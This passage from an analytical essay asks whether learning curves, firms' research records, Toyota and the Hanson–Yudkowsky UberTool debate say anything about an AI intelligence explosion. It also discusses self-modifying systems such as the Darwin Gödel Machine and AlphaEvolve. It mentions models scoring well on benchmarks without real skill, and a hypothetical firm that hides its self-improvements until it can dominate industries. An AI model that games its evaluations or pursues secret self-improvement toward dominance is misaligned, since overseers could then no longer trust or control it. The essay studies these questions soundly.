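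Under either description, chip density grew at a fairly steady exponential rate and did not explode. This is better evidence for the sceptic than any aeroplane example, because chip engineers could change the product freely. They also used each generation of computers to help design the next, so the industry had its own recursive loop, although people remained essential to it.

### Thorstad's argument, and what growing effort does to it

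In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses these findings to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are in the shallows and easy to fool, and each later catch takes longer. He cites drug research, where a billion dollars of spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also cites agricultural research, on which rich countries increased their spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991. Growth in yields per acre fell by 15% over that period, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

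Thorstad argues that AI researchers could not remove fishing-out, even if they were better than human ones, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". He grants that AI would find it easier to absorb earlier discoveries, which now takes human scientists years. But even a slow decline in productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

That seems right as a claim about productivity. But an explosion depends on productivity multiplied by effort, and Thorstad himself says that his point about falling productivity is not a claim about how much research effort AI systems might supply. In the chip industry, productivity halved about every ten years while effort doubled, so the two cancelled out. Productivity presumably fell because of the discoveries engineers had already made, not because time had passed. Density had to rise about 35-fold for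 productivity to halve. If the industry had always doubled its effort every five years instead of every ten, it could have made each 35-fold gain in five years, and progress would have been twice as fast despite the same depletion of ideas.

Progress would still have been steady. It can keep speeding up only if the growth of research effort keeps speeding up too, and human research can't manage this for long because there are only so many people to hire. AI is different because its product can also do research. Suppose an improvement in AI halves the productivity of further AI research. The next improvement of that size comes sooner if the first one also triples the amount of research AI systems can do, but later if it raises that amount by only half. Nobody knows with any confidence which case is closer to the truth for AI software, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*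 attributes much of the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence.

Thorstad also argues that effort has to include everything research needs. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Power stations and chip factories take time to build, and a million additional AI researchers would not by themselves change that. This is a stronger objection than fishing-out, because it limits effort as well as productivity. Thorstad is arguing against growth that continues until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so his position is consistent with a tenfold acceleration that then levels off, though most people would still find such an acceleration worrying.

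Extending the comparison from factories to laboratories therefore partly supports the sceptic, because it shows that open-ended work does not produce an explosion by itself. But the researchers in the record were human, and their number grew only as fast as firms and governments could train and pay them. If a difference between AI and firms counts only when it removes the cause of the bound, then how fast AI's research effort could grow matters much more than whether its product is fixed.

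### Is the AI's own task open-ended?

The critic's objection also assumes that improving an AI system is an open-ended task. It is open-ended as Good described it, but in practice AI developers train and test their systems against targets that are mostly fixed.

For a language model, the main one is training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls with computing power along a curve of the same form as Wright's. Each doubling of computing power cut loss to about 97% of its previous level, a very shallow learning curve. Later versions of the formula add a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable however well one understands it. Thorstad points out that such a relationship falls well short of explosive growth, and that a shortage of data or too small a model can slow progress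 further.

Possible reductions in a model's loss are finite, as are possible reductions in the labour needed to build an aeroplane, so a sceptic could say that AI is also refining a fixed product. But loss covers a much wider range of abilities than labour hours do. Predicting text well involves chemistry when the text is a chemistry paper and programming when it is a program. A model can gain an ability that no earlier model had while its loss falls by only a percent or two, so the fall in loss may barely reflect the new ability, just as the labour hours did not reflect the new bomber's range.

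The choice of unit matters here too. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in several fields, including computer chess and Go, where the gains were measured in Elo ratings. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. We can't tell from the shape of a curve whether the underlying ability is levelling off unless we know what a point on the scale represents.

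Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are fixed in a more damaging way. Each has a set list of tasks and a top score, and a system can approach that score without becoming equally good at the work the test is supposed to represent. This applies to tests of AI research too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI research has been automated, and proposes tracking other quantities, such as capital's share of research spending.

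Reed (2026) bases the argument of *The Goodhart Singularity* on this weakness. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre, cut off from the economy, to become excellent at its tests but disappoint at everything else.

Reed thinks that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that coding is unusual because the internet is full of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. A model can learn to predict every word of a politician's biography without ever practising winning an election. Better sample efficiency (learning more from each example) won't help much where there are no examples.

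Reed doubts that the AI could simulate the missing experience. First, the AI researchers would have to grade performance at jobs they don't yet understand. Grading goes wrong even in coding. On SWE-Bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, people reveal what they want by choosing between real offers, so the information doesn't exist until somebody makes the offers, a point Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Reed also considers whether the AI might invent a learning method so good that it could pick up any job within moments of leaving the data centre, and replies that the AI would need a varied supply of real problems to find out which method was best.

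Reed concludes that superintelligence would arrive only as fast as AI spreads through the economy, not that it is impossible. Although Reed's essay is about AI policy, it helps the firm argument by proposing a cause of the bound that firms and AI would share. A company also learns whether a new product is any good by selling it and waiting for customers to respond, and smarter staff would not make that happen much sooner.

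The best reply is that AI research may be an exception. Reed allows in a footnote that coding is a clear exception, because an AI developer is its own customer for code. Much of AI research looks similar, since a developer can test for itself whether a new training method produces a better model for the same money. Replying to an earlier argument of this type, a commenter on the newsletter Interconnects said that developers can measure whether an AI's research idea improved performance and train the AI on the result, at least at small scale. The commenter added that developers can also train the AI to forecast how experiments will turn out. If so, the loop that matters most for an intelligence explosion could run largely on experience from inside the data centre.

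This answer is reasonable but incomplete. "Improved performance" again means performance on some measure, and ideas that work at small scale may not work at large scale. It also doesn't explain how a superb AI researcher would become a superb drug designer. The commenter expects abilities to carry over, because many of the things models can already do come from generalising to tasks fairly unlike those they were trained on. Reed disagrees, partly because developers keep paying engineers to build practice environments that each fix a single weakness, which would make little sense if general ability were about to emerge without them. This is some evidence for Reed's view, but a company might well buy such environments simply because they bring returns sooner.

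Reed's argument is also about an isolated AI, but AI companies sell their models, and where customers agree to share data, the work provides practice. How much this speeds up learning will differ between jobs. Thousands of copies of a model can handle customer complaints at once and learn by the evening which replies worked, but they can't make a five-year drug trial end earlier. So I expect Reed's limit, if it holds, to slow improvement a great deal in some abilities and hardly at all in others, roughly as improvement varies between firms in different industries.

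The fixed-product objection rules out using the slope of an aircraft learning curve, or the point where it levels off, to estimate how fast or how far an AI could improve. A forecaster who wants a number from the history of firms should take it from their research, where the product was free to change. The objection doesn't justify ignoring firms altogether, since they have done open-ended research for a century without runaway improvement. But that record doesn't show what would happen if the researchers themselves improved, which was Yudkowsky's objection to extrapolating Moore's law.

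## Can a firm redesign the way it learns?

A firm can't give its researchers better brains, but it can change what they know, what they work on and how they test their ideas. The first step of the firm argument is that firms improve their own means of improving. A learning curve alone can't establish this, so it matters whether firms actually make these changes.

### Practice and deliberate change

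Adler and Clark (1991), in *Behind the Learning Curve*, tried to separate practice from deliberate change at a company that made electronic equipment. In first-order learning, people get better at a task by repeating it, as when an assembler gets faster at fitting a circuit board. Second-order learning is deliberate change to how people work or learn, for example through engineering changes, training or experiments. An engineer might redesign the board so that it is easier to fit, which changes the task the assembler practises.

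Adler and Clark modelled productivity in two of the company's departments, using cumulative output, engineering changes and workforce training. In terms of unit cost, a simple model of this type is

C = C1 × n^(−b) × e^(−cE − dT)

where E is the amount of engineering work so far, T is the amount of training so far, and e is about 2.718. Without any engineering or training, this is the ordinary learning curve. If c is positive, engineering lowers cost by more than practice alone would, and if c is negative, engineering raises it. The number d does the same job for training.

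*Inside the Learning Curve*, a review of learning-curve research by Lapré (2011), reports that engineering raised productivity in one department while training disrupted it, and that the opposite happened in another. Adler and Clark thought that the effect of engineering depended largely on the reason for the change. A change that makes the product easier to build should help the factory, while one that makes the product perform better can disrupt production. Two departments are too few to show how common either result is, but they show that deliberate efforts to learn can disrupt productivity.

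Lapré and his colleagues found a more systematic explanation in a factory that made tyre cord, the reinforcement inside tyres. They sorted quality-improvement projects by whether each had produced "know-why", an understanding of cause and effect, and "know-how", a tested way of acting on it. Projects that produced plenty of both made waste fall faster, while those that produced know-why with little know-how slowed the decline. The latter often came from experts in the firm's central research department, whose theories weren't ready for a working factory. One production line, which the factory ran as a learning laboratory, consistently produced both know-why and know-how. The firm tried to copy this "model line" in other plants, but the results were disappointing because the plants neglected to win over their managers and to bring together people with different kinds of knowledge.

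Learning rates vary widely, and firms partly control their own rate, the b in the learning curve. In 1984 John Dutton and Annie Thomas collected more than 100 studies and found progress ratios from 55% to 108%. If the first unit costs 100, unit 1,024 costs about 0.25 on a 55% curve, 11 on an 80% curve and 216 on a 108% curve, where costs rise with experience. Some of this variation presumably comes from differences between products, but rates also vary between firms in the same industry and between parts of the same firm. Sixteen hospitals that adopted the same new type of heart surgery learned it at quite different speeds. Researchers examined two of them closely and found differences in how the surgeons coached their teams, whether the teams stayed together and whether they held debriefings. Lapré concludes that managers are responsible for the learning rate and shouldn't treat it as a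 given.

In some cases, practice may not be the main cause of the improvement. A 2000 study by Gavin Sinclair and colleagues suggested that a large cumulative output leads a firm to expect large future sales, which makes research more worthwhile, and that the research lowers costs. In semiconductor factories, accumulated engineering work explained the early gains in a new process better than accumulated output did.

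The first step of the firm argument is therefore better supported than it would be by a learning curve alone. Still, many organisations do little second-order learning. Researchers watched hospital nurses deal with 120 problems, and in 92% of cases the nurses patched the problem and ignored its possible causes. They had heavy workloads, took some pride in coping, and were reluctant to take up doctors' time. None of these obstacles is a limit on what human brains can learn, so we can't assume that firms have already improved their learning as far as human ability allows.

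### A steeper curve is not an accelerating one

A deliberate change can lower cost once, or it can make all later learning faster. A firm on an 80% curve with a unit cost of 100 will reach a cost of about 10.7 after ten more doublings of cumulative output. If engineers first find a redesign that cuts the cost by 20%, and nothing else changes, the final cost will be 8.6, the same as one extra doubling would have achieved. If managers instead improve the way the firm learns, moving it to a 75% curve, the final cost will be 5.6.

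Even moving to a steeper curve doesn't produce an explosion. If cumulative output doubles every year, costs fall by 25% a year instead of 20%, and the rate then stays at 25%. With output growing at that steady pace, progress accelerates only if the firm keeps steepening its curve. It would have to keep getting better at improving how it learns, and there is much less evidence that firms do that.

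### How far up firms go

Management researchers describe a firm's abilities as a hierarchy. *Understanding Dynamic Capabilities* (Winter, 2003) uses the term "zero-level" capabilities for the abilities by which a firm makes its living, such as building and selling cars. A dynamic capability changes, extends or creates such abilities, as a standing process for developing new car models does. The firm could also have a capability for improving its development process, another for improving that one, and so on. Winter acknowledged that some scholars doubted whether dynamic capabilities exist, and that others thought firms either had them from the start or never got them.

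Collis (1994) argued in *How Valuable are Organizational Capabilities?* that a rival that is better at "learning to learn" can overtake a firm with excellent capabilities, and that a rival with a still higher ability can overtake that rival in turn. Because there is no top level, Collis thought that researchers would never find the ultimate source of competitive advantage. This is a regress of explanations, so it doesn't imply that any firm moves up through many of these levels, even though it somewhat resembles Good's chain of machines designing better machines.

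Winter suggests that cost stops firms from adding ever higher levels of routines for change. A dynamic capability requires regular, expensive activity, even in years when the firm has little to change. A firm that seldom needs to change can improvise instead, which Winter calls "ad hoc problem solving". Zollo and Winter, in *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, add that routines for learning may cost more than they are worth in a fairly static industry. Where conditions change quickly and unpredictably, a firm has to keep updating the learning routines themselves.

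If cost is what stops firms from redesigning how they learn, an AI that made redesign cheap could go further. But this would help much less if the benefits also shrink from one level to the next, and there is some evidence that they do. *Second-order dynamic capabilities* (2014) examines firms' ability to improve their own ability to change. The higher ability affected performance mostly through the lower one, and the two were substitutes, so firms that were already good at changing gained less from the higher ability. An intelligence explosion would seem to require progress at one level to make progress at the next more valuable. The evidence is indirect, though, because a firm's performance also depends on its rivals and its prices, and may be a poor measure of how fast the firm is improving.

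### Toyota

Toyota is a well-documented example of a firm that moved up several levels of learning. Fujimoto (2018), in *Evolution of Organizational Capabilities in Manufacturing*, attributes three abilities to it: making cars consistently well, routinely improving its methods, and turning accidents, constraints and borrowed ideas into new routines. Fujimoto calls the last of these evolutionary learning capability.

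The business historian Michael Cusumano gives several examples in *Manufacturing Innovation*. In the 1930s Toyota couldn't afford American blueprints and equipment, so it bought cheap general-purpose machine tools, which later made it easier to introduce new models. In 1948 Taiichi Ohno, who ran much of its production, told workers in the engine shop to fetch parts from the previous station only when they needed them. He had read in a newspaper that American aircraft factories and supermarkets did something similar. Without piles of spare parts, workers were more attentive to mistakes and heard about them sooner, and Cusumano thinks this made them learn faster.

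Toyota also has a rule about how to improve. Montana State University's *Four Rules in Use* lists four principles that Steven Spear and Kent Bowen drew from studying the company. Three concern ordinary work, such as how customers and suppliers pass on requests. The fourth requires employees to make every improvement using the scientific method, under a teacher's guidance and at the lowest possible level of the organisation.

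In 1950 the entire Japanese motor industry made 31,597 cars and trucks, little more than the United States made in a day. Yet Toyota and Nissan matched and then doubled American productivity during the 1960s, with about as much capital per employee. A forecast based on cumulative output would have put the American companies far ahead.

But Toyota's progress doesn't seem to have accelerated much. Cusumano reports that productivity at Toyota's and Nissan's subsidiaries tripled between 1960 and 1983, and that the parent companies improved slightly more slowly. Tripling in 23 years is just under 5% a year. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, Toyota's efficiency "jumped" by 5.5% in 2004 in the operations that an industry study covered. These are different measures of different plants, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the ability to improve had been compounding for four decades,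 we would expect a much bigger jump.

Nissan, Mazda and other competitors also copied Toyota's methods in the 1960s and 1970s, and American firms narrowed the gap later. WardsAuto describes a huge difference in labour productivity between Japanese and Detroit carmakers in 1990. By 2005, the gap between the best and the others was little more than nine labour hours per vehicle. Imitation helps explain why Toyota didn't take over the industry, but not why its own improvement stayed at around 5% a year, because Toyota could still use its methods after others adopted them.

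Fujimoto stops at three levels partly to avoid an infinite chain of explanations. He also thinks a firm acquires an evolutionary capability through a unique series of events, so there is no stable pattern to test a hypothesis against. His three levels therefore reflect the limit of what researchers can usefully study, and Toyota may have improved itself in ways that don't fit them.

### A firm that only improves its tools

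Toyota improved its methods to sell cars. UberTool, the imaginary company in the posts that open the volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky, would put almost all its effort into improving the tools it uses to make tools. Hanson says one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. These links can form loops, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, which run better software. Tools in short loops with strong links should improve especially fast. Hanson thinks such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

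Hanson asks readers to imagine that they are venture capitalists considering UberTool, a company that has found a promising set of tools and plans to spend millions on a rapid burst of improvements to them. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince these investors that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation on the scale of human brains or industry. He said he would also be suspicious if it talked about return on investment, because its founders would not be acting as if they believed in their plan.

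Engelbart's laboratory came closest to a real UberTool, though Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Hanson stresses how favourable its position was. Computers offered unusually tight loops of self-improvement, and by 1962 Engelbart understood this and a good deal about what the tools would look like. He led a skilled team for years, and its 1968 demonstration impressed an audience of a thousand computer professionals, but the team never took off.

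Hanson attributes this to the lack of a large community to supply the small insights. He even doubts that travelling through time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. In his view, Engelbart already had most of the big ideas, but however good they were, one small team could not supply the small insights too.

### Why 20% became 2%

Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the rest of the world, but attributes this more to the limits of the human brain. Engelbart wrote enthusiastically about cutting and pasting text instead of retyping it. Suppose he expected this to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their work is dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be only 2%, because most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a word processor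 can't change.

The factor of ten is an illustration that nobody has measured. But the reasoning applies to any tool that speeds up the visible part of a job, and it matters most for inventing, where the visible part may be small. Yudkowsky compares Engelbart's tools to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If the compiler processes its own code, it may become 50% faster, but it doesn't get better at finding ways to speed up programs, so processing its code again adds nothing.

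Hanson and Yudkowsky are closer here than they may seem. If insights come from unaided brains, and tools help those brains only slightly, the way to get more insights is to have more brains, which is why a large community matters in Hanson's account. They disagree about what happens when the tool can itself have insights. Hanson asks why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would fail. Yudkowsky says it would be "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind and could automate more and more of the intellectual work the rest of the world now does.

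### The in-house share

Yudkowsky also argues that an organisation gains little from improving its own research if most of the progress it uses comes from outside. Engelbart's team wrote its own software but depended on other people for chips, electricity and most of computer science. The in-house share is the fraction of the progress an organisation uses that it produces itself. If a company's in-house share is 1%, making its researchers 50% more productive speeds up the progress available to it by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky observes that companies and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way, so a gain of 0.5% would be too small to notice.

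Combining his two examples gives an even smaller figure. If a tool that its inventor expects to add 20% adds only 2%, and the in-house share is 1%, the tool raises overall progress by 0.02%.

The in-house share also determines how much a gain in researchers' productivity leads to further gains. Suppose, generously, that every extra 1% of progress makes the company's researchers 1% more productive. If the in-house share is 1%, a 50% productivity gain leads to 0.5% more progress, which leads to another 0.005%, and so on. The table adds up these increments for different shares, ignoring compounding.

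| In-house share | Extra progress in the first round | Extra progress over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 450% |
| 100% | 50% | No limit |

Yudkowsky uses k, a term borrowed from nuclear chain reactions, for the size of each round relative to the one before. A cascade dies out if k is below 1. In the table, k equals the in-house share only because of the generous assumption. If an extra 1% of progress made researchers only 0.5% more productive, k would be 0.5 even for a company that produced everything itself. Yudkowsky accepts this, and doesn't think Engelbart would have succeeded even by making his own chips and supplying his own power, because using computers to improve computers didn't give a large enough return.

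The low share of progress that a firm produces in-house seems a good explanation of why no firm has pulled far ahead of the world. But the world produces all the progress it uses, and its engineers use computers to design computers, and its economic growth has still been fairly steady for long periods. A low in-house share can't explain that, so something else must keep the returns down. One candidate is the limits of the unaided brain, and another is that ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded from their measurements.

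A firm can also spread its improvements to suppliers it doesn't fully own, although this takes persuasion and time. Toyota's and Nissan's subsidiaries accounted for about half the cost of each small car in 1983, and Cusumano describes how the two carmakers worked with them to improve their production systems. The boundary of a firm is therefore less of a barrier than Yudkowsky suggests when he argues that a company can't improve its inputs as long as somebody else makes them.

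AI projects have in-house shares too. A laboratory that buys its chips and relies on research published elsewhere is in much the same position as Engelbart, even if the software it builds is a very capable AI. Its in-house share rises if that AI can take over work that outsiders used to do, such as designing chips.

### Which parts of an AI can change

Redesigning the learner can mean several different things for a system built on a language model:

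| Part of the AI system | What it does | Closest counterpart in a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | Gives the model tools, divides up tasks and checks results | Procedures, equipment and management |
| Prompts and stored memory | Supply instructions and notes from earlier work | Manuals and records |
| Training data | Supplies the examples from which the model learns | Training courses and the choice of work |
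| Weights | Numbers inside the model that hold what it has learned | What employees know and can do |
| Training algorithm | Turns examples into changes in the weights | The way a brain learns from experience |
| Architecture | Fixes how the model's parts connect | The structure of the brain |

Firms change the first four all the time. They can also influence which brains they employ. In one of the semiconductor studies in Lapré's review, screening tests and training in quality control were associated with faster improvement. But a firm can't produce a new kind of brain or change how an existing one turns experience into skill.

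Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed AI systems that modify themselves and classified them by whether they change their prompts, memory, weights or surrounding code. They also distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework, from strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving. Almost all the systems they reviewed are weak, and they conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. Many of the systems stop improving after a few rounds, often because they can't reliably evaluate whether a change has helped.

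The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers first described in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own software. It consists of a language model and the software that lets the model write and run programs. It keeps an archive of its earlier versions, picks one, has it propose a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. Over many rounds, its score on SWE-Bench, a test of bug fixing, rose from 20% to 50%. Because the agent's job is to edit code, getting better at the test should also make it better at editing itself. But its language model stayed the same, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent still depended on tests written by people. In these respects it resembles Toyota, where employees kept rewriting the procedures by which they worked and learned, while their brains stayed the same.

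AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to write and test algorithms. Among other things, it made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Gemini thus helped improve its own training, but most of the speedup in the calculation didn't carry over to training as a whole, much as in Yudkowsky's example of the typewriter. A single early result can't show how large such gains become when the AI can also propose new training algorithms or architectures.

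Zhang and colleagues also focus on systems that modify themselves with little human help. An AI developer that uses one model to help build the next can change everything in the table at once, including the architecture.

In most of the table, firms and AI differ in degree. Both can rewrite their procedures, though a program can do it in minutes and a carmaker takes years. They differ in kind on the training algorithm and the architecture, because a firm has nothing equivalent that it can redesign.

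H2 is the hypothesis that self-improvement explodes only when a system improves its base learner and the returns are high enough. People who believe H2 need to apply the same definition of "improves its base learner" to firms and AI systems. If rewriting the procedures around a fixed learner counts, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Toyota both meet the first half of the condition, and Toyota's steady 5% a year is some evidence against H2. If only a new training algorithm or architecture counts, Toyota's record is almost no evidence for or against H2, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's success isn't an example of the process H2 describes.

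## Where a firm's know-how is kept, and what changes if the learner can be rewritten

Critics of the firm argument focus mainly on the human brain. They argue that workers carry a firm's know-how in their heads, so it fades when they stop practising, leaves when they resign and spreads only as fast as they can teach it. They add that workers can learn a great deal without changing the brain they learn with. An AI system would escape both limits, because its developers can copy what it has learned and rewrite how it learns.

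A firm might avoid one of these limits and still face the other, so they need separate tests. The claim about know-how is easier to check, and it is only partly true.

### A car plant that barely relied on memory

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) follows nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant over a year. The plant's computers logged several hundred operations on each car, along with any defects. The economists measured improvement by defects instead of costs because costs depended on the speed of the line, which often changed with demand. The carmaker had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and introduced team working, so the plant was starting almost from scratch. The machinery stayed the same all year, so new equipment can't explain the improvement, whereas it partly explained the gains in building Liberty ships.

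Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year. The fitted curve has a b of about 0.3, so a tenfold rise in cumulative output halves defects. This b corresponds to a progress ratio of about 81%, close to the one Wright found for the labour cost of aeroplanes. Once the economists had allowed for the number of cars built, the passage of time brought no further improvement.

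Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second, whose workers had spent a week watching the first. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the new workers were probably less experienced on average, because senior workers mostly chose the first shift. Yet their defect rate was lower than the first shift's from the start, and it averaged 5–10% lower over the year. If the know-how had been in the first shift's heads, the newcomers should have made many more mistakes. Levitt and colleagues can't rule out that the first shift passed on everything it knew during that week, but they point out that this would only have brought the newcomers' defect rate down to the first shift's.

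Absences did little harm either. The economists estimated that 10% more absences went with only about 1.5% more defects. The stations with the most defects on one shift also tended to have the most on the other, although different people worked at them.

The plant had a simple way of getting know-how out of people's heads. Each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came by to discuss which to fix. A fix might mean moving a tool or changing the order of operations, and afterwards nobody needed to remember the problem. In the version of their study published in 2013, Levitt, List and Syverson conclude that workers played an important part in acquiring the plant's knowledge but did not retain most of it.

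### Know-how that fades or fails to spread

This was one plant doing highly standardised work, and other researchers have found that know-how is much harder to keep. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990), a study of the yards that built the Liberty ships, concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly, so cumulative output greatly overstates how much of it a yard retains. Yards that opened later started out more productive than the early ones had, but once a yard was running, it did not seem to benefit from what other yards were learning.

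In 2000 the economist Lanier Benkard reported something similar for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. The cost of each aircraft rose after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. An ordinary learning curve can't explain this, because cumulative output never falls. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept only 61% of its stock of experience from one year to the next, and that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to another. A 1995 study of pizza franchises found that shops forgot even faster, keeping about 47% of their knowledge from one month to the next.

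Later work has greatly reduced some of these estimates. Peter Thompson went back to the original wartime records for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and concluded that forgetting in the shipyards was much slower than earlier researchers had reported and "may well be zero". Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski similarly challenged the L-1011 result. Two of them had worked on aircraft costs for McDonnell Douglas, one of Lockheed's competitors. They found that strikes and parts shortages accounted for much of the increase that Benkard had attributed to forgetting. During strikes, managers worked the production line, and costs rose only slightly before returning to normal.

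The clearest case of know-how leaving with workers comes from ambulance companies. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance trips to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. The records tracked individual paramedics, so David and Brachet could separate the skills people lost through lack of practice from the experience a company lost when people left. Departures contributed twice as much to the companies' forgetting as lack of practice did. A paramedic at a roadside can't rely on a rearranged workstation, and ambulance companies can't save the hardest cases for their best people because they have to send the nearest crew.

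Where a firm keeps its know-how therefore depends on the work. I expect research laboratories to be more like ambulance companies than car plants, because much of a good researcher's skill is hard to write down. So the critics may be right about the workers who matter most for an intelligence explosion.

But even severe forgetting doesn't explain why firms fail to accelerate, because with steady output, improvement slows even when nothing is forgotten. Suppose a car plant builds 4,000 cars a week and loses 5% of its accumulated experience every week. Its experience stops growing at the equivalent of 80,000 cars, where the weekly loss is also 4,000, and defects stop falling. If the plant then stops forgetting altogether, its experience grows again by 4,000 cars a week. With a b of 0.3, halving defects takes ten times as much experience, or 800,000 cars, which the plant reaches after another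 180 weeks. The next halving takes about 35 years.

### Know-how and the ability to learn

Know-how lets a plant build a car with 10 defects instead of 70, while the ability to learn determines how much know-how the plant gains from a given amount of experience. A better-placed tool can preserve a solution for as long as it stays there, but people in the car plant still had to notice the next problem and think of a fix.

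There is some evidence that this plant became better at making cars without becoming better at learning. Each doubling of output cut defects by about 20% on the original version of the car, but by only 12–14% on the two versions launched later in the year. If experience had improved the plant's ability to learn, the cuts on the later versions should have been larger. The comparison is a little unfair, because the plant had presumably already fixed many of the problems that the versions shared. But it also got no better at containing mistakes. A defect on one car made defects more likely on at least the next 15, perhaps because a worker who stopped to fix it had less time for the cars behind. Levitt and colleagues found that this effect was about as strong at the end of the year as at the beginning.

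Even when second-order learning makes a firm's learning curve steeper, the base learner is still a human brain. A sceptic can reply that human brains have changed too. Learning to read physically changes part of the brain. Average intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), which psychologists often attribute to schooling, nutrition and a more abstract culture. Engineers also now do much of their thinking with computers. If all this counts as improving the learner, people have long done it without causing an intelligence explosion, and the chip industry's steady progress already includes the benefits.

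The sceptic has a good point, and Bloom and colleagues' figures strengthen it. They show that research productivity fell over the same decades in which test scores, education and computers improved. So if people did become better learners, they didn't improve enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

The critics can answer that these changes were small and slow compared with redesigning the learner. Psychologists disagree about how much of the Flynn effect reflects a better ability to learn rather than familiarity with the kind of puzzle in the tests. Schooling also has to start again with each child, and a physicist spends about 20 years learning what earlier physicists knew. Better textbooks can shorten this a little, but nobody can pass on an improved brain. Computers, like Engelbart's tools, sped up only part of an engineer's work.

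I think the critics have the stronger argument, though by a smaller margin than they usually suppose. We can't use past improvements in everything around the brain to predict what would happen if the learning mechanism itself improved. But those improvements do show that moderately better learners are not enough. The critics' argument therefore depends on large gains from redesigning an AI's base learner, and the history of firms provides no evidence that redesign would bring them.

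### Copying and pooling

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that storing and transferring know-how would be very different for AI. He thinks people focus too much on how clever individual AI systems will be and too little on what they could do together because they are digital. A company could copy its best engineer, including skills the engineer can't explain, or a whole team that works well together. It would pay for the training once and spread the cost over every copy. A central model could send out specialised copies of itself and take back what each had learned. Patel is only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

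Patel also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people, who can't be copied, so a company can't reproduce what made it successful. The tyre-cord firm that failed to spread the methods of its model line had this problem on a small scale. Branwen's answer is a convincing explanation of why no firm has outgrown all the others. Like a low in-house share, it explains less well why the whole economy has not accelerated without limit, because good methods eventually spread between firms.

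Exact copying would prevent the forgetting that ambulance companies suffer when paramedics leave, which David and Brachet estimate is about two-thirds of the total. Pooling experience would also help, but the learning curve suggests that the benefit would grow much more slowly than the experience. If 1,000 identical car plants shared everything they learned, each could draw on 1,000 times as much experience as it would have alone. With a b of 0.3, this would cut defects to about an eighth, since 1,000^(−0.3) is about 0.13. Even this assumes that the plants don't all keep discovering the same things. An eightfold improvement would be a large advantage over a competitor, but the plants would gain it only once, and afterwards they would move along the same flattening curve as before.

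The economists Martin Beraja and Eduard Talamàs have estimated what faster learning would be worth to the whole American economy. Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, imagine a technology that does two things. It allows each new business to start at the productivity it would otherwise reach in maturity, and it allows founders to foresee which businesses would close early, so that they never open them. In their model, this multiplies total output by

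(y × ℓ)^(1 − ν)

where y is the size of a mature business relative to the average one, ℓ is its expected lifespan relative to the average, and ν, which they set at 0.75, determines how strongly returns diminish as a business gets bigger. They count individual workplaces, not whole companies. American workplaces that opened before 1977 are about 2.7 times the average size and have an expected lifespan of 68 years, against an average of 10. The formula then gives about 2.1, so output roughly doubles. If the technology speeds up only the first six years of learning, output rises by about 24%. Only around a quarter of the doubling comes from higher productivity, and most of the rest comes from having more businesses, because fewer close early.

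Some evidence suggests that AI can already do a little of this. Beraja and Talamàs cite a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 14% on average. The least experienced workers gained most, apparently because the assistant had learned the best workers' habits and suggested them to everyone else.

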